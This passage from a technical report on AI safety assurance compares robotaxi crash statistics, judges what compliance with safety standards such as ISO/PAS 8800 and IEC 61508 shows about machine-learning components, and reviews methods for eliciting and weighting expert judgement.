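| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.28 |

For Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two benchmarks agree almost exactly once the correction for unreported crashes is removed. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still more than three times as high as the IIHS study's. Geography must explain much of this gap, because Waymo drove mainly within the dense city during the study period, whereas the study's urban area includes Oakland and other surrounding places. The gap between the benchmarks helps explain why Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco while the IIHS study finds only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there, although the two also count different kinds of crash. Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent police reporting may also be responsible.

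In Waymo's figures, the human injury rate is nearly three times as high in San Francisco as in Los Angeles, but Waymo's own rate is slightly lower, at 0.67 per million miles compared with 0.86. Either Waymo's cars handle dense streets unusually well, or the San Francisco benchmark is too high. Replacing that benchmark with the IIHS rate for San Francisco, with the same correction for unreported crashes, lowers Waymo's total reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 71%, which does not change the overall conclusion.

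Results for a single city can also be based on very few crashes. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but Waymo had only two crashes there in about half a million miles. With one fewer crash, its rate would have been 48% lower than that of human drivers. The study also had too few cyclist crashes to show whether Waymo did better or worse than human drivers. There were three, and the confidence interval ran from 62% fewer to 269% more than human drivers. Over a larger mileage, Waymo now reports 9 cyclist injury crashes where human drivers would have had 65.

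Unlike ordinary cars, Waymo's taxis often travel empty. Nobody was inside the taxi in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. Of those 31 crashes, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes in which the taxi was occupied. Injuries therefore fell partly because there were fewer people to injure. Waymo answers that its figures include people outside the car, and that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board. The point about airbags is the stronger reply, because airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes.

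Waymo can't yet adjust for other differences, such as time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the human mileage data are available only as annual averages. Waymo's figures also cover only surface streets, and they don't support claims about motorways or snow.

### Who counts, and who publishes

Waymo employees wrote the 56.7-million-mile study. They chose the outcomes, the benchmark and the corrections, and any of those choices could have favoured the company without anyone intending it. Waymo points to peer review and its public data files, which list the miles driven by area and the federal identifier of every crash. Outsiders can recompute the results from these files with different assumptions.

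The IIHS study is the most useful check because its researchers counted crashes differently and still found a large reduction. It isn't completely independent, because the mileage came from Waymo and the companies wrote the crash descriptions, often with parts blacked out. A company can also leave details out of its reports. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and NHTSA later settled with Cruise over the company's failure to report the crash fully.

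Selective publication is a bigger problem for judging the industry than for judging Waymo, because published crash rates mostly describe the company that did well. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its mileage in enough detail to work out a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, another robotaxi company, but could not convert these counts to rates without the mileage. A company with a poor record has little reason to volunteer its mileage. Cruise has also stopped operating, and Uber's programme ended after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018.

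*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every company that files reports, without using mileage data. If one type of crash falls by a larger percentage than crashes overall, its share shrinks, so the mix can show which types driverless cars are relatively good at avoiding. But it can't show whether they crash less overall, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

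An older method, induced exposure, replaces distance driven with a count of crashes of a type that the technology should not affect. Researchers studying automatic braking have used crashes in which the car was hit from behind. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues doubt that this can work for a driverless car, which controls everything it does and so may influence every type of crash. In the IIHS figures, Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often per mile than human drivers, though that result falls just short of statistical significance. If an analyst assumed that the two rates were equal and used these crashes in place of mileage, the 61% reduction in side-impact and angle crashes would shrink to about 35%.

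The *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) is the most developed guidance on making these comparisons. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. The checklist grew out of a meeting in Washington in January 2024, and its authors came from Waymo, Cruise, IIHS, insurers and universities. It makes fifteen recommendations, in three groups of five.

- **Quality and validity.** Researchers should match the two sets of crashes and miles, prefer outcomes that anyone can measure directly, and put a number on the uncertainty. Where a bias remains, they should test how much it matters or err towards underestimating the safety of the automated fleet.
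- **Transparency.** They should name every data source, describe the fleet and where it operated, and document each step well enough for someone else to repeat it.
- **Interpretation.** They should ask a specific question, draw no conclusion that the design can't support, and be careful about extending results from minor crashes to severe ones.

The last recommendation is to report crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. Suppose one fleet goes from 750,000 to 1 million miles between crashes and another from 250,000 to 500,000. Both gain 250,000 miles, but the first has cut its crash rate by 25% and the second by 50%.

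The checklist covers most of the distortions described so far, and according to Waymo it is becoming an international standard. But it has no item about who carries out a study or about fixing the analysis in advance. To address both gaps, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, propose that developers publish their benchmarks before they have results, justify the period they report on, and let independent researchers use the data. Waymo says it already publishes its benchmarks first and runs each comparison once the mileage is large enough to detect a difference. This reduces the temptation to pick favourable outcomes, as long as the company keeps to the plan when the results are bad.

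### How pooling can mislead

A correct overall rate can still give the wrong answer for a particular use. Suppose a driverless fleet has had 9 incidents in 9 million km on easy roads and 10 incidents in 1 million km in city centres. The pooled rate is 19 incidents in 10 million km, or 1.9 per million. Now the operator plans a service that will do 80% of its driving in city centres. If the rates on each kind of road stay the same, the service should expect

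0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 incidents per million km,

which is more than four times the pooled rate.

A confidence interval doesn't reveal the problem. The 95% interval for the pooled rate runs from about 1.1 to 3.0, which excludes the correct answer. It accounts only for chance and assumes that future driving will resemble past driving. A realistic interval for the new service would be far wider, roughly 4 to 15, because nearly all the risk comes from city centres, where the operator has only 1 million km of experience.

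Comparisons with human drivers can mislead in the same way. If human drivers have 2 incidents per million km on easy roads and 8 in city centres, and do half their driving on each, their average is 5 and the fleet appears to be 62% safer. Weighting the human rate to match the fleet's own mix of roads, as Waymo does, lowers it to 2.6 and shrinks the fleet's advantage to 27%. The weighted comparison fairly describes the fleet's past, but the planned service would still have about 21% more incidents per km than human drivers on the same routes.

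As with staged tests, the remedy is to calculate a separate rate for each kind of road and weight it by that road's share of the target domain. Splitting the data makes each count smaller, though. Waymo says it pools all its software versions to avoid small counts, and adds that recent miles dominate the total. They do, since it drove almost four fifths of the 271.3 million miles after January 2025. But pooling could still obscure a fault in the newest version for some time.

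### A weaker record: AI medical devices

AI medical devices have no comparable record, even though hospitals use hundreds of them. American manufacturers must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined the reports for about 950 machine-learning devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023. They concluded that the reporting system is inadequate for judging whether such devices are safe and effective. Reports often lack basic information, and the standard malfunction categories suit broken hardware better than a model that has become less accurate because its patients no longer resemble those in its training data.

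The reports also don't include how often people used the device. A hundred reports might come from ten thousand scans or ten million, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them, or use the 3/p rule to bound the rate when there are no reports.

Failures are also harder to notice than a car crash. Suppose a hospital uses software to flag possible bleeding on brain scans, and the software misses a small bleed. If the radiologist relies on it and misses the bleed too, the patient may get worse the next day, and the staff may attribute that to the original injury. The manufacturer receives no report, because nobody knows the software made a mistake. To find such errors, the hospital would need a second radiologist to reread a random sample of the scans the software had passed as clear.

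## What does compliance with a standard prove about an AI component?

When a product has no usable record, as with most medical AI, its manufacturer can still show that it followed a standard. Safety standards draw on what engineers have learned from earlier failures, and they require developers to carry out activities such as analysing hazards, reviewing requirements and testing to a certain depth. The tug's manufacturer can use a certificate to argue that its developers took these precautions and that dangerous faults are therefore unlikely.

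The weak point in a safety argument based on a standard is the inference from compliance to safety. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, describe software safety standards as recipes for judging safety indirectly. The objectives in DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, concern things an assessor can check, such as whether developers reviewed the requirements and how much of the code their tests exercised. None of them measures what the software contributes to the safety of the aircraft, or even whether the software is correct.

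### Process, target or argument

*Towards Assessing Necessary Competence* (Holloway and Johnson, 2014) explains that engineers usually divide standards into prescriptive and goal-based ones. For an AI component, it also matters whether a goal-based standard sets a numerical target or requires an argument.

Prescriptive standards set out a process, and an assessor can check fairly objectively whether a step such as a review took place. In *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, Fenton and Neil (1998) wanted compliance with every safety standard to be checkable in this way. But a team can hold all its reviews on schedule and still fail to consider the fitter who kneels behind a trolley.

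A measurable target is more directly connected to safety. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. For a safety function in frequent use, the lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and the highest requires fewer than one per 100 million. The tug's detector could meet its claim and still miss somebody about every 1,200 hours (50 days). If every miss counted as a dangerous failure, the detector would be about 80 times too unreliable for the lowest level, and the bumper would have to provide most of the protection. By the 3/p rule, demonstrating even the lowest level takes 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, or 34 years for one tug. IEC 61508 therefore applies its figures mainly to random hardware failures, and for software it recommends techniques for each level.

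Other standards, called goal-based, require an argument and leave the developer to choose the evidence. This suits new technology, but the result depends heavily on who reviews the argument. People often claim that goal-based standards demand more competent regulators than prescriptive ones, and Holloway and Johnson proposed experiments to test this claim.

### The older base: IEC 61508 and ISO 26262

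The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. According to IEC (2026), voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026. The new text clarifies how the standard applies to AI, but it adds few AI requirements and refers users to guidance elsewhere.

The draft scope in *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, from Britain's national standards body, BSI, divides AI into technology classes, which the 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 explains. Engineers can develop and review class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and nobody has yet identified sufficient methods for class III. The draft covers class I outright, but class II only together with the extra requirements of a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It mentions class III only in connection with the hardware that runs the algorithm. A pedestrian detector with fixed weights would probably fall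 into class II, so compliance with IEC 61508 alone would not be enough.

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles and covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, trace its software requirements to the single principle that enough rigour in development reduces the risk from software failure to an acceptable level. The required rigour increases with the risk, from level A to level D, and the standard lists 83 software methods for achieving it. Salay and Czarnecki worked out how many of the verification methods (which check each design step against the one before) and testing methods are still usable with machine learning, giving more weight to those the standard recommends more strongly.

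| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but engineers can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification exists, but engineers can't interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

A neural pedestrian detector has both problems at once. Salay and Czarnecki did not score that combination, but it can only leave fewer methods.

Their analysis predates the second edition of ISO 26262, which was published in December 2018 and is still in force. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted a third edition in 2027 that would tailor the software part to machine learning. In March 2026 the vocabulary part was still a working draft and had several rounds of comments and votes to go through, so 2027 now looks optimistic.

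### The newer documents

A detector can work exactly as trained and still fail to recognise a kneeling fitter. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards like this, where nothing has malfunctioned. It requires developers to look for the conditions that trigger such failures and test for them. But the standard mostly addresses the whole vehicle, and Salay and Czarnecki noted that an early draft had no counterpart to the detailed software requirements in ISO 26262. Simkin's *AI and Functional Safety* (2023) lists an annex as the part of ISO 21448 that deals with machine learning.

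ISO/PAS 8800 goes further into the AI component, and developers use it to build a safety argument for that component. It came out in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full International Standard. According to ISO (2024), it covers machine learning in general without detailing particular methods such as deep neural networks.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, shows how this works using the example of a camera system that detects stop signs. The developers start with the vehicle and derive more specific requirements step by step.

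| Level | Requirements in the example |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | No more than a set number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| Detector | Finds the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres; places it within 1.2 metres of its true position; reports a false sign in at most about 1% of frames |
| Trained model | Scores at least 0.90 for mean average precision across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage |
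| Data | Images resemble those from the vehicle's camera, show only signs found on British roads, include each sign equally often and represent every viable combination of conditions |

Mean average precision is a score between 0 and 1 that combines how many of the signs the model finds, how many of its detections are right and how well it locates the signs. None of the ISO/PAS 8800 requirements that Hawkins lists includes a numerical limit. The developer chooses the 0.90 and has to justify it as sufficient for all three detector requirements.

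Errors can easily enter between one level and the next. Suppose the detector recognises 19 out of 20 stop signs in every frame but never recognises the twentieth, which is faded. It finds the sign in 95% of frames on average, yet a car that passes 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles would miss 10 of them completely. If it instead missed 5% of frames at random, the car would almost never miss a whole sign. The allowance for false signs has a similar problem. At 30 frames a second, 1% of frames is 18 false signs a minute, so the car is safe only if other software filters them out. A reviewer should ask for the miss rate per sign, since the vehicle-level requirement was about missed signs.

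The data also require judgement. The example uses about 52,000 images from German roads. The developers remove signs that Britain doesn't have, but the dataset still lacks signs that only Britain has. They find too few images of heavy rain, so they create more with generative AI and check a random sample. The network's initial weights come from an autonomous truck. These choices are sensible and the developers document them, but each relies on a claim that one thing is similar enough to another, such as generated images of rain to real ones.

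For the final tests, people who didn't develop the model assemble a separate set of images. One aim is to show that the model spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver. The chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale. To compare this result with a driver's performance, the developers would also need to know how well people see signs in the same haze, and how the artificial haze relates to real fog.

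ISO is already replacing the document. It marked the document for revision in February 2026, 14 months after publication, and in October registered a successor as a project for a full International Standard. One part will contain general requirements, and more detailed requirements for particular AI methods will follow.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, covers the safety argument for the whole system. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), which cites the standard's third edition from 2023, developers must support each safety claim with evidence and reasoning, and the evidence can include compliance with ISO 26262 or ISO 21448. But Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) warn in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* that following guidance on safety arguments can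 hardly guarantee a strong enough argument.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean worked out how to extend aviation's usual development process to neural networks. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting W-shaped process. Conventional development follows a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests. The W adds steps for managing data, training the model and checking what it learned. Developers then test the model again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer, because the conversion can change how it performs. Finally, they check independently that the data met the requirements and that the team used the data correctly.

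EASA opened its first guidance for consultation in 2021, covering AI that assists a human. By then, a joint committee of the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE had begun work on a standard for machine learning in aviation. The W-shaped process is a research result, and the report by EASA and Daedalean says explicitly that nobody should expect certification based on it.

### Does following a standard make software safer?

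Wiels (2014), in *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards*, stated the assumption behind certification as a theorem: software that conforms to the standard is correct. She did not claim that anyone could prove it formally, but suggested trying in order to find out what the theorem depends on. Even a proof would not establish safety, because correct software can be unsafe. For example, a detector could meet every written requirement and still be dangerous because none of the requirements covered kneeling people.

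Wiels presented the idea at a workshop that Graydon and Holloway organised in 2014 on how to find out whether software safety standards work. They found little compelling evidence that the standards do, and no agreement on what "work" should mean. A standard might reduce uncertainty about the software, prevent particular mistakes, keep incompetent companies out of the market, or just give certifiers the leverage to demand a safer design.

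The effect of complying with a standard is difficult to measure. Serious failures of certified software are so rare that the accident counts for two standards would probably not differ significantly. Companies also have little reason to publish their defect records. Researchers could test individual techniques, for example by planting faults in code and counting how many of them reviewers find, but a technique's value may depend on which other techniques developers use with it.

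Defenders of the standards point out that airliners depend on a great deal of certified software and that aviation has an excellent safety record. One researcher whom Graydon and Holloway quote claims that standards-based approaches have lowered accident rates "dramatically" in some industries. Graydon and Holloway find this unconvincing because careful developers might produce safe software with or without a standard. Several people at the workshop thought the best teams would do so.

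Despite that objection, the record is good evidence that aviation's whole system of standards, independent certifiers and experienced companies produces safe aircraft. But it doesn't show how much the text of the standard contributes. If developers work more carefully because they expect an outside audit, a company that assesses its own compliance may get worse results from the same standard. An AI company that adopts aviation's paperwork without its certifiers therefore can't rely on aviation's record.

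Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offer a better defence. DO-178C has 26 objectives for Level D software, where failure has minor consequences, and 71 for Level A, where failure could be catastrophic. Rushby and colleagues suggest that the extra work gives assessors more confidence that the software has no dangerous faults at all. Let q be the probability that it has none, and f the probability that software with such faults fails on any one flight. The chance of completing n flights without a failure is then

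q + (1 − q)(1 − f)ⁿ

The chance of no dangerous failure in n operations never falls below q, the probability that the software has no dangerous faults, however large n becomes. If compliance justifies 99% confidence that the software has no such faults, the software has at least a 99% chance of never failing dangerously during the life of the fleet. Test flights alone could never support such a claim, because an aircraft may make only about 1,000 of them before certification, while the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights by 2014.

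The theory explains what regulators do, but nobody has measured q. Rushby and colleagues suggest estimating it by asking certifiers how many of 100 compliant systems they would expect ever to fail, or by counting compliant systems that have never failed. They acknowledge weaknesses in both methods.

For a trained detector, q is effectively zero, because everyone expects it to miss somebody eventually. The formula then reduces to (1 − f)ⁿ, the expression behind the 3/p rule. Compliance may have lowered f, but the developers still have to measure f. Rushby and colleagues' defence does apply to the conventional software around the detector, such as the braking code.

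### Why the evidence is weaker for AI

Code coverage requirements, for example, lose most of their value with a trained model. For the most critical aircraft software, tests must exercise every decision in the code and show that each condition can affect the outcome. Graydon and Holloway report that experts disagree about how useful this is even for conventional software. In a neural network, the code mostly multiplies and adds numbers in the same sequence for every image, and the learned behaviour is in the weights. One picture of an empty lane may therefore exercise nearly all of the code, so the tug's manufacturer could report almost complete coverage even if no test image contained a person.

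The newer standards also have little experience behind them. The requirements in IEC 61508 and DO-178C reflect decades of building safety-critical software, including the mistakes. ISO/PAS 8800 is two years old, and a new car model takes several years to develop, so few cars designed under it from the start can be on the road yet. The committee is already revising it, although nobody can know yet whether those cars have fewer accidents.

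Until such data exist, the requirements rest largely on what committee members agree is sensible. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the IET, a British engineering institution, states that there are no generally agreed norms for good safety practice with AI. Experts also disagree about what ISO/IEC TR 5469 says. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) write in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* that it requires a safety argument, while Wolny and colleagues say that it doesn't consider safety arguments. Two assessors who disagreed about this could reach different verdicts on the same detector.

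Wolny and colleagues acknowledge that an argument-based standard has no better evidence behind it than a prescriptive one. Its practical advantage is that a reviewer can see why the developer thinks the trials in Hall A are sufficient, and can object.

Compliance can matter in law whether or not it makes a product safer. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, authorities must presume that a machine built to an officially recognised European standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. But Wolny and colleagues found no structured argument in the regulation or the EU's AI Act that meeting their requirements makes a machine safe. A manufacturer that relies on the presumption still needs a separate argument for safety.

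A certificate does support narrower claims. If an independent assessor has checked the tug's development against ISO/PAS 8800, a reviewer has reason to believe that the developers analysed the hazards, kept their test images separate from the training images and looked for gaps in the data. In Hawkins and Kelly's terms, this is mostly backing evidence for the detector's measured miss rate.

### When no standard fits

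The nuclear industry has strict software standards, but they predate any plans to use machine learning in a reactor. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a non-binding joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), recommends working out which parts of the existing standards still apply and what to do about the rest.

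Its main example is an AI system that helps reactor operators make decisions in a control room. No standard covers such a system specifically, but there are standards for control rooms, for safety software and for classifying systems by their importance to safety. The operating company would first identify the most appropriate of these. It would then do a gap analysis, looking for requirements that it can't apply because of something unusual about the AI system. Finally, it would choose ways to control the risk that each gap leaves. These could be AI techniques that give some insight into how the system might fail, or conventional equipment to which existing standards fully apply.

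For the tug, the main results might look like this.

| Part | What existing standards cover | Gap | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes and speed limiter | Design, testing and failure rates | None that comes from the AI | Follow the standards |
| Program that runs the detector | Coding, reviews and code coverage | Coverage reveals little about what the model learned | Trials with a random sample of people in Hall A |
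| Trained model | Limits on dangerous failures | No complete specification to check it against | Bumper and low speed, with standards that apply in full |
| Training images | Little in the older standards | Kneeling people may be missing | Data requirements from ISO/PAS 8800, and a survey of the hall |

A reviewer can learn more from this table than from a certificate for the whole tug, because it shows where the standards are no longer useful. But a team that doesn't know how its detector fails won't find the requirements that no longer work, so its table will be incomplete.

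The regulators also repeat the old engineering rule of using the simplest technology that will do the job, because engineers can analyse its failures more completely. Sometimes this means not using AI at all. Where AI is worth using, they favour independent layers of protection, so that safety never depends on one component. They accept that a failure may be tolerable if the benefit clearly outweighs the risk, for example when a robot handles radioactive material in a sealed glove box and spares a worker the radiation dose. But they think using AI would be very hard to justify where a failure would have very serious consequences that no conventional system could prevent.

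Another of their examples shows why the analysis should extend beyond components with an official safety role. An AI system analyses maintenance data from a power station's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then has more unexpected shutdowns, some of which also cause the reactor to shut down. The reactor's protection system has to work each time, so the AI system has increased how often a failure of that protection system would matter.

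## How can expert opinion be collected and checked?

The table of gaps for the tug already relies on expert opinion. Someone had to judge that code coverage reveals little about a trained model and that a survey of the hall would help fill the holes in the training images. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, think expert judgement will inevitably have a role in safety arguments, because people can rarely be certain of a claim about reliability and much of their doubt comes from gaps in their knowledge.

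Other judgements are easier to overlook. A hazard list depends on someone's opinion that it is complete. Severity ratings are also judgements, and Lee and colleagues point out that people discussing AI safety often have to infer severity before any harm has occurred. When the manufacturer applies its trial results to ordinary shifts, it judges that the people in the trials resemble the people at work. An assessor who uses Bayesian statistics must choose a prior confidence before counting the data.

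### Which judgements do engineers make well?

In *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, Strigini (1996) reviewed the psychology of judgement for safety engineers. Experts are probably fairly good at finding errors in a design, because they recognise cues they have met before. They are worse at noticing what is missing and at estimating the probability of rare events. To develop reliable intuition, an engineer must see many similar cases, with relevant information about each, and learn how they turned out. Hardly anyone can do this for very rare failures. To judge reliably that a product will fail less than once in a billion hours, for example, an engineer would need to have watched similar products achieve that. Strigini would more readily trust an expert who says a system will miss such a target, because that expert may well have seen projects fail.

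*Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) describes a 1978 experiment in which psychologists asked people how probable various reasons were for a car not starting. Some people saw seven categories. Others saw only three of these plus "all other problems", and they gave the three causes higher probabilities than the first group did. An incomplete hazard list can therefore look more complete than it is. If the tug's team lists people who walk, people who stand and "other", it will probably underestimate the probability of "other", which includes the kneeling fitter.

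### Cooke's classical model

Structured expert elicitation collects opinions through a fixed procedure rather than casually. The classical model, which Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s, tests experts before using their judgments.

1. The analyst writes the target questions and a set of test questions. The analyst knows the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.
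2. Each expert answers every question with three numbers. Asked how many times a week somebody kneels in the tug's lane, a fitter might answer 4, 15 and 60. This means a 5% chance that the true number is below 4, an even chance that it is below 15, and a 5% chance that it is above 60.
3. The analyst counts how many true answers to the test questions fall into each of the four ranges that these numbers create, and calculates a calibration score.
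4. The analyst also calculates an information score, which is higher for experts who give narrower ranges.
5. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, drops experts whose calibration is below a cut-off, and averages the remaining probability distributions by weight. The analyst picks the cut-off that gives this average the best score on the test questions.

A perfectly calibrated expert would, in the long run, have 5% of true answers in the lowest range, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Call these shares p₁ to p₄, and the shares actually observed over N questions s₁ to s₄. The analyst calculates

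T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

The calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds T. That is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would fit this badly, or worse, through bad luck. If the answers to ten questions fall 2, 3, 3 and 2 times in the four ranges, then

T = 20 × (0.2 ln 4 + 0.3 ln 0.667 + 0.3 ln 0.667 + 0.2 ln 4) ≈ 6.22

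and the score is about 0.10.

| True answers in each range | Outside the expert's 90% range | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 of 10 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0 of 10 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 of 10 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 6 of 10 | 15.01 | 0.002 |

The highest possible score on ten questions is 0.83, because a perfect score would require half an answer to fall in a range. The expert in the second row may have given very wide ranges, which is why the method also needs an information score. The last two experts differ by only two answers, but if their ranges are equally narrow, the one who scored 0.10 gets over 50 times the weight of the other.

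Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, advise against reading much into small differences in score. With ten questions, the chi-squared curve is a poor approximation, and an exact calculation for the third expert gives about 0.06 instead of 0.10. In one of their examples, an expert scores 0.83, while a colleague who gives the same ranges but gets four middle estimates exactly right scores 0.39. An exact hit counts as falling in the lower of two neighbouring ranges, so the colleague's answers are split less evenly between them. Hanea and Nane treat any score above about 0.05 as good, so they would call both experts well calibrated. But the weights use the raw scores, so the colleague would get less than half as much influence as the other expert.

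### SHELF and the search for agreement

The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which relies on discussion. In *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF*, O'Hagan (2023) teaches a procedure that starts with individual judgements and ends with a shared one.

1. A facilitator runs a workshop and a recorder notes the decisions and the reasons for them. The experts read the same summary of the evidence and agree on exactly what they are estimating.
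2. Each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, then a middle value, then the points that divide the probability into quarters or thirds. Alternatively, the expert places counters on a grid to show which values are likely.
3. The facilitator displays all the distributions, and the experts explain why theirs differ.
4. The group agrees on the probabilities that a rational impartial observer would give after reading the evidence and listening to the discussion. The experts need not abandon their own opinions.
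5. The facilitator fits a curve to these probabilities, explains what it implies, and lets the group correct it.

Discussion can uncover mistakes that an average would hide. Suppose the production manager thinks that people kneel in the lane 5 times a week, while a fitter says 40. Discussion may reveal that the manager counted only planned maintenance. The average, 22.5, would then be wrong both for planned maintenance and for kneeling overall.

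But the fitter might also keep quiet because the manager is in the room. O'Hagan acknowledges that senior or forceful people can dominate a group, and that seeking consensus can make the result overconfident. SHELF depends on the facilitator to prevent this and doesn't require test questions that would show whether the facilitator succeeded.

### Delphi and IDEA

In the older Delphi method, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers over several rounds. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction as the core principles of structured elicitation. With anonymity, a fitter can more easily contradict a manager, but it is harder to discover when the two are counting different things.

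The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a compromise. The experts study the question, and each gives a private first estimate. They then see each other's estimates and discuss them, mainly to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. Each expert then gives a private second estimate, and the analyst averages these, so the experts don't need to reach a consensus.

| | When experts discuss | How the analyst gets one answer | Test questions |
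|---|---|---|---|
| Classical model | Before estimating, if at all | Average weighted by test scores | Essential |
| SHELF | After private estimates | The group agrees on a distribution | Not required |
| IDEA | Between two private estimates | Average of the second estimates | Optional |

### Does weighting experts by their scores help?

In early evidence for the classical model, performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that this result is less impressive than it looks because the weighted average was judged by the same score, and on the same questions, used to set the weights.

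A fairer test uses some questions to set the weights and others to judge the result. The first attempts left out one question at a time. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies in one such analysis, which could be chance. Of two larger analyses by another team, one found a significant advantage and the other did not.

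Colson and Cooke argue that testing performance weights by leaving out one question at a time is biased against those weights, and they give a coin example. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2. Ten tosses produce five heads and five tails, so the experts deserve equal weight, and their average is 0.5. If an analyst holds out one tail as the test, the remaining tosses give the first expert four times the weight of the second. The weighted average then gives tails a probability of only 0.32, although the held-out toss was tails. Holding out a head likewise lowers the probability of heads to 0.32.

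They therefore set the weights with 80% of the test questions and scored the result on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. A study with ten questions has 45 such splits. Performance weights scored better in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the analysis to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights scored better in 42.

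The advantage came from narrower ranges. On the remaining questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5, so neither did badly, but a test with only a handful of questions is unlikely to detect a poor source. Someone who needs a cautious upper limit on a failure rate may reasonably prefer equal weights. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, also cite some evidence that equal weights do about as well as the alternatives or only slightly worse.

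Some experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty, at least within one exercise. Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between experts were only noise by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If they were, the average calibration score in the real panels should have beaten 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

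The weights for a particular panel can still be very unstable. A study of ice sheets used 20 experts and 16 test questions, and calculated weights from different sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight from at least one set. For seven of them, the weight ranged from none of the total to all of it, depending on the set. Cooke and colleagues accept that their results validate the method, not any specific set of weights. Cooke also invented the method he is testing, though the data are public.

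The same data support an easier improvement, asking experts for ranges even when only a single figure is needed. In one exercise, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their middle estimates was 533, and the true number was 200. Averaging the full distributions and then taking the middle value gave an answer quite close to 200, with or without performance weights, because a few very high guesses no longer dominated. Across 570 questions, averaging middle estimates produced errors about 1.46 times as large as averaging distributions with equal weights, and about 1.65 times as large as averaging them with performance weights. Most of the gain therefore came from combining the distributions. For a panel of five, the tug's manufacturer could use the test questions mainly to spot badly calibrated experts, and calculate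 the result with both equal and performance weights. The panel hasn't settled the claim if it holds under only one of the two weightings.

### Safety experts and failure probabilities

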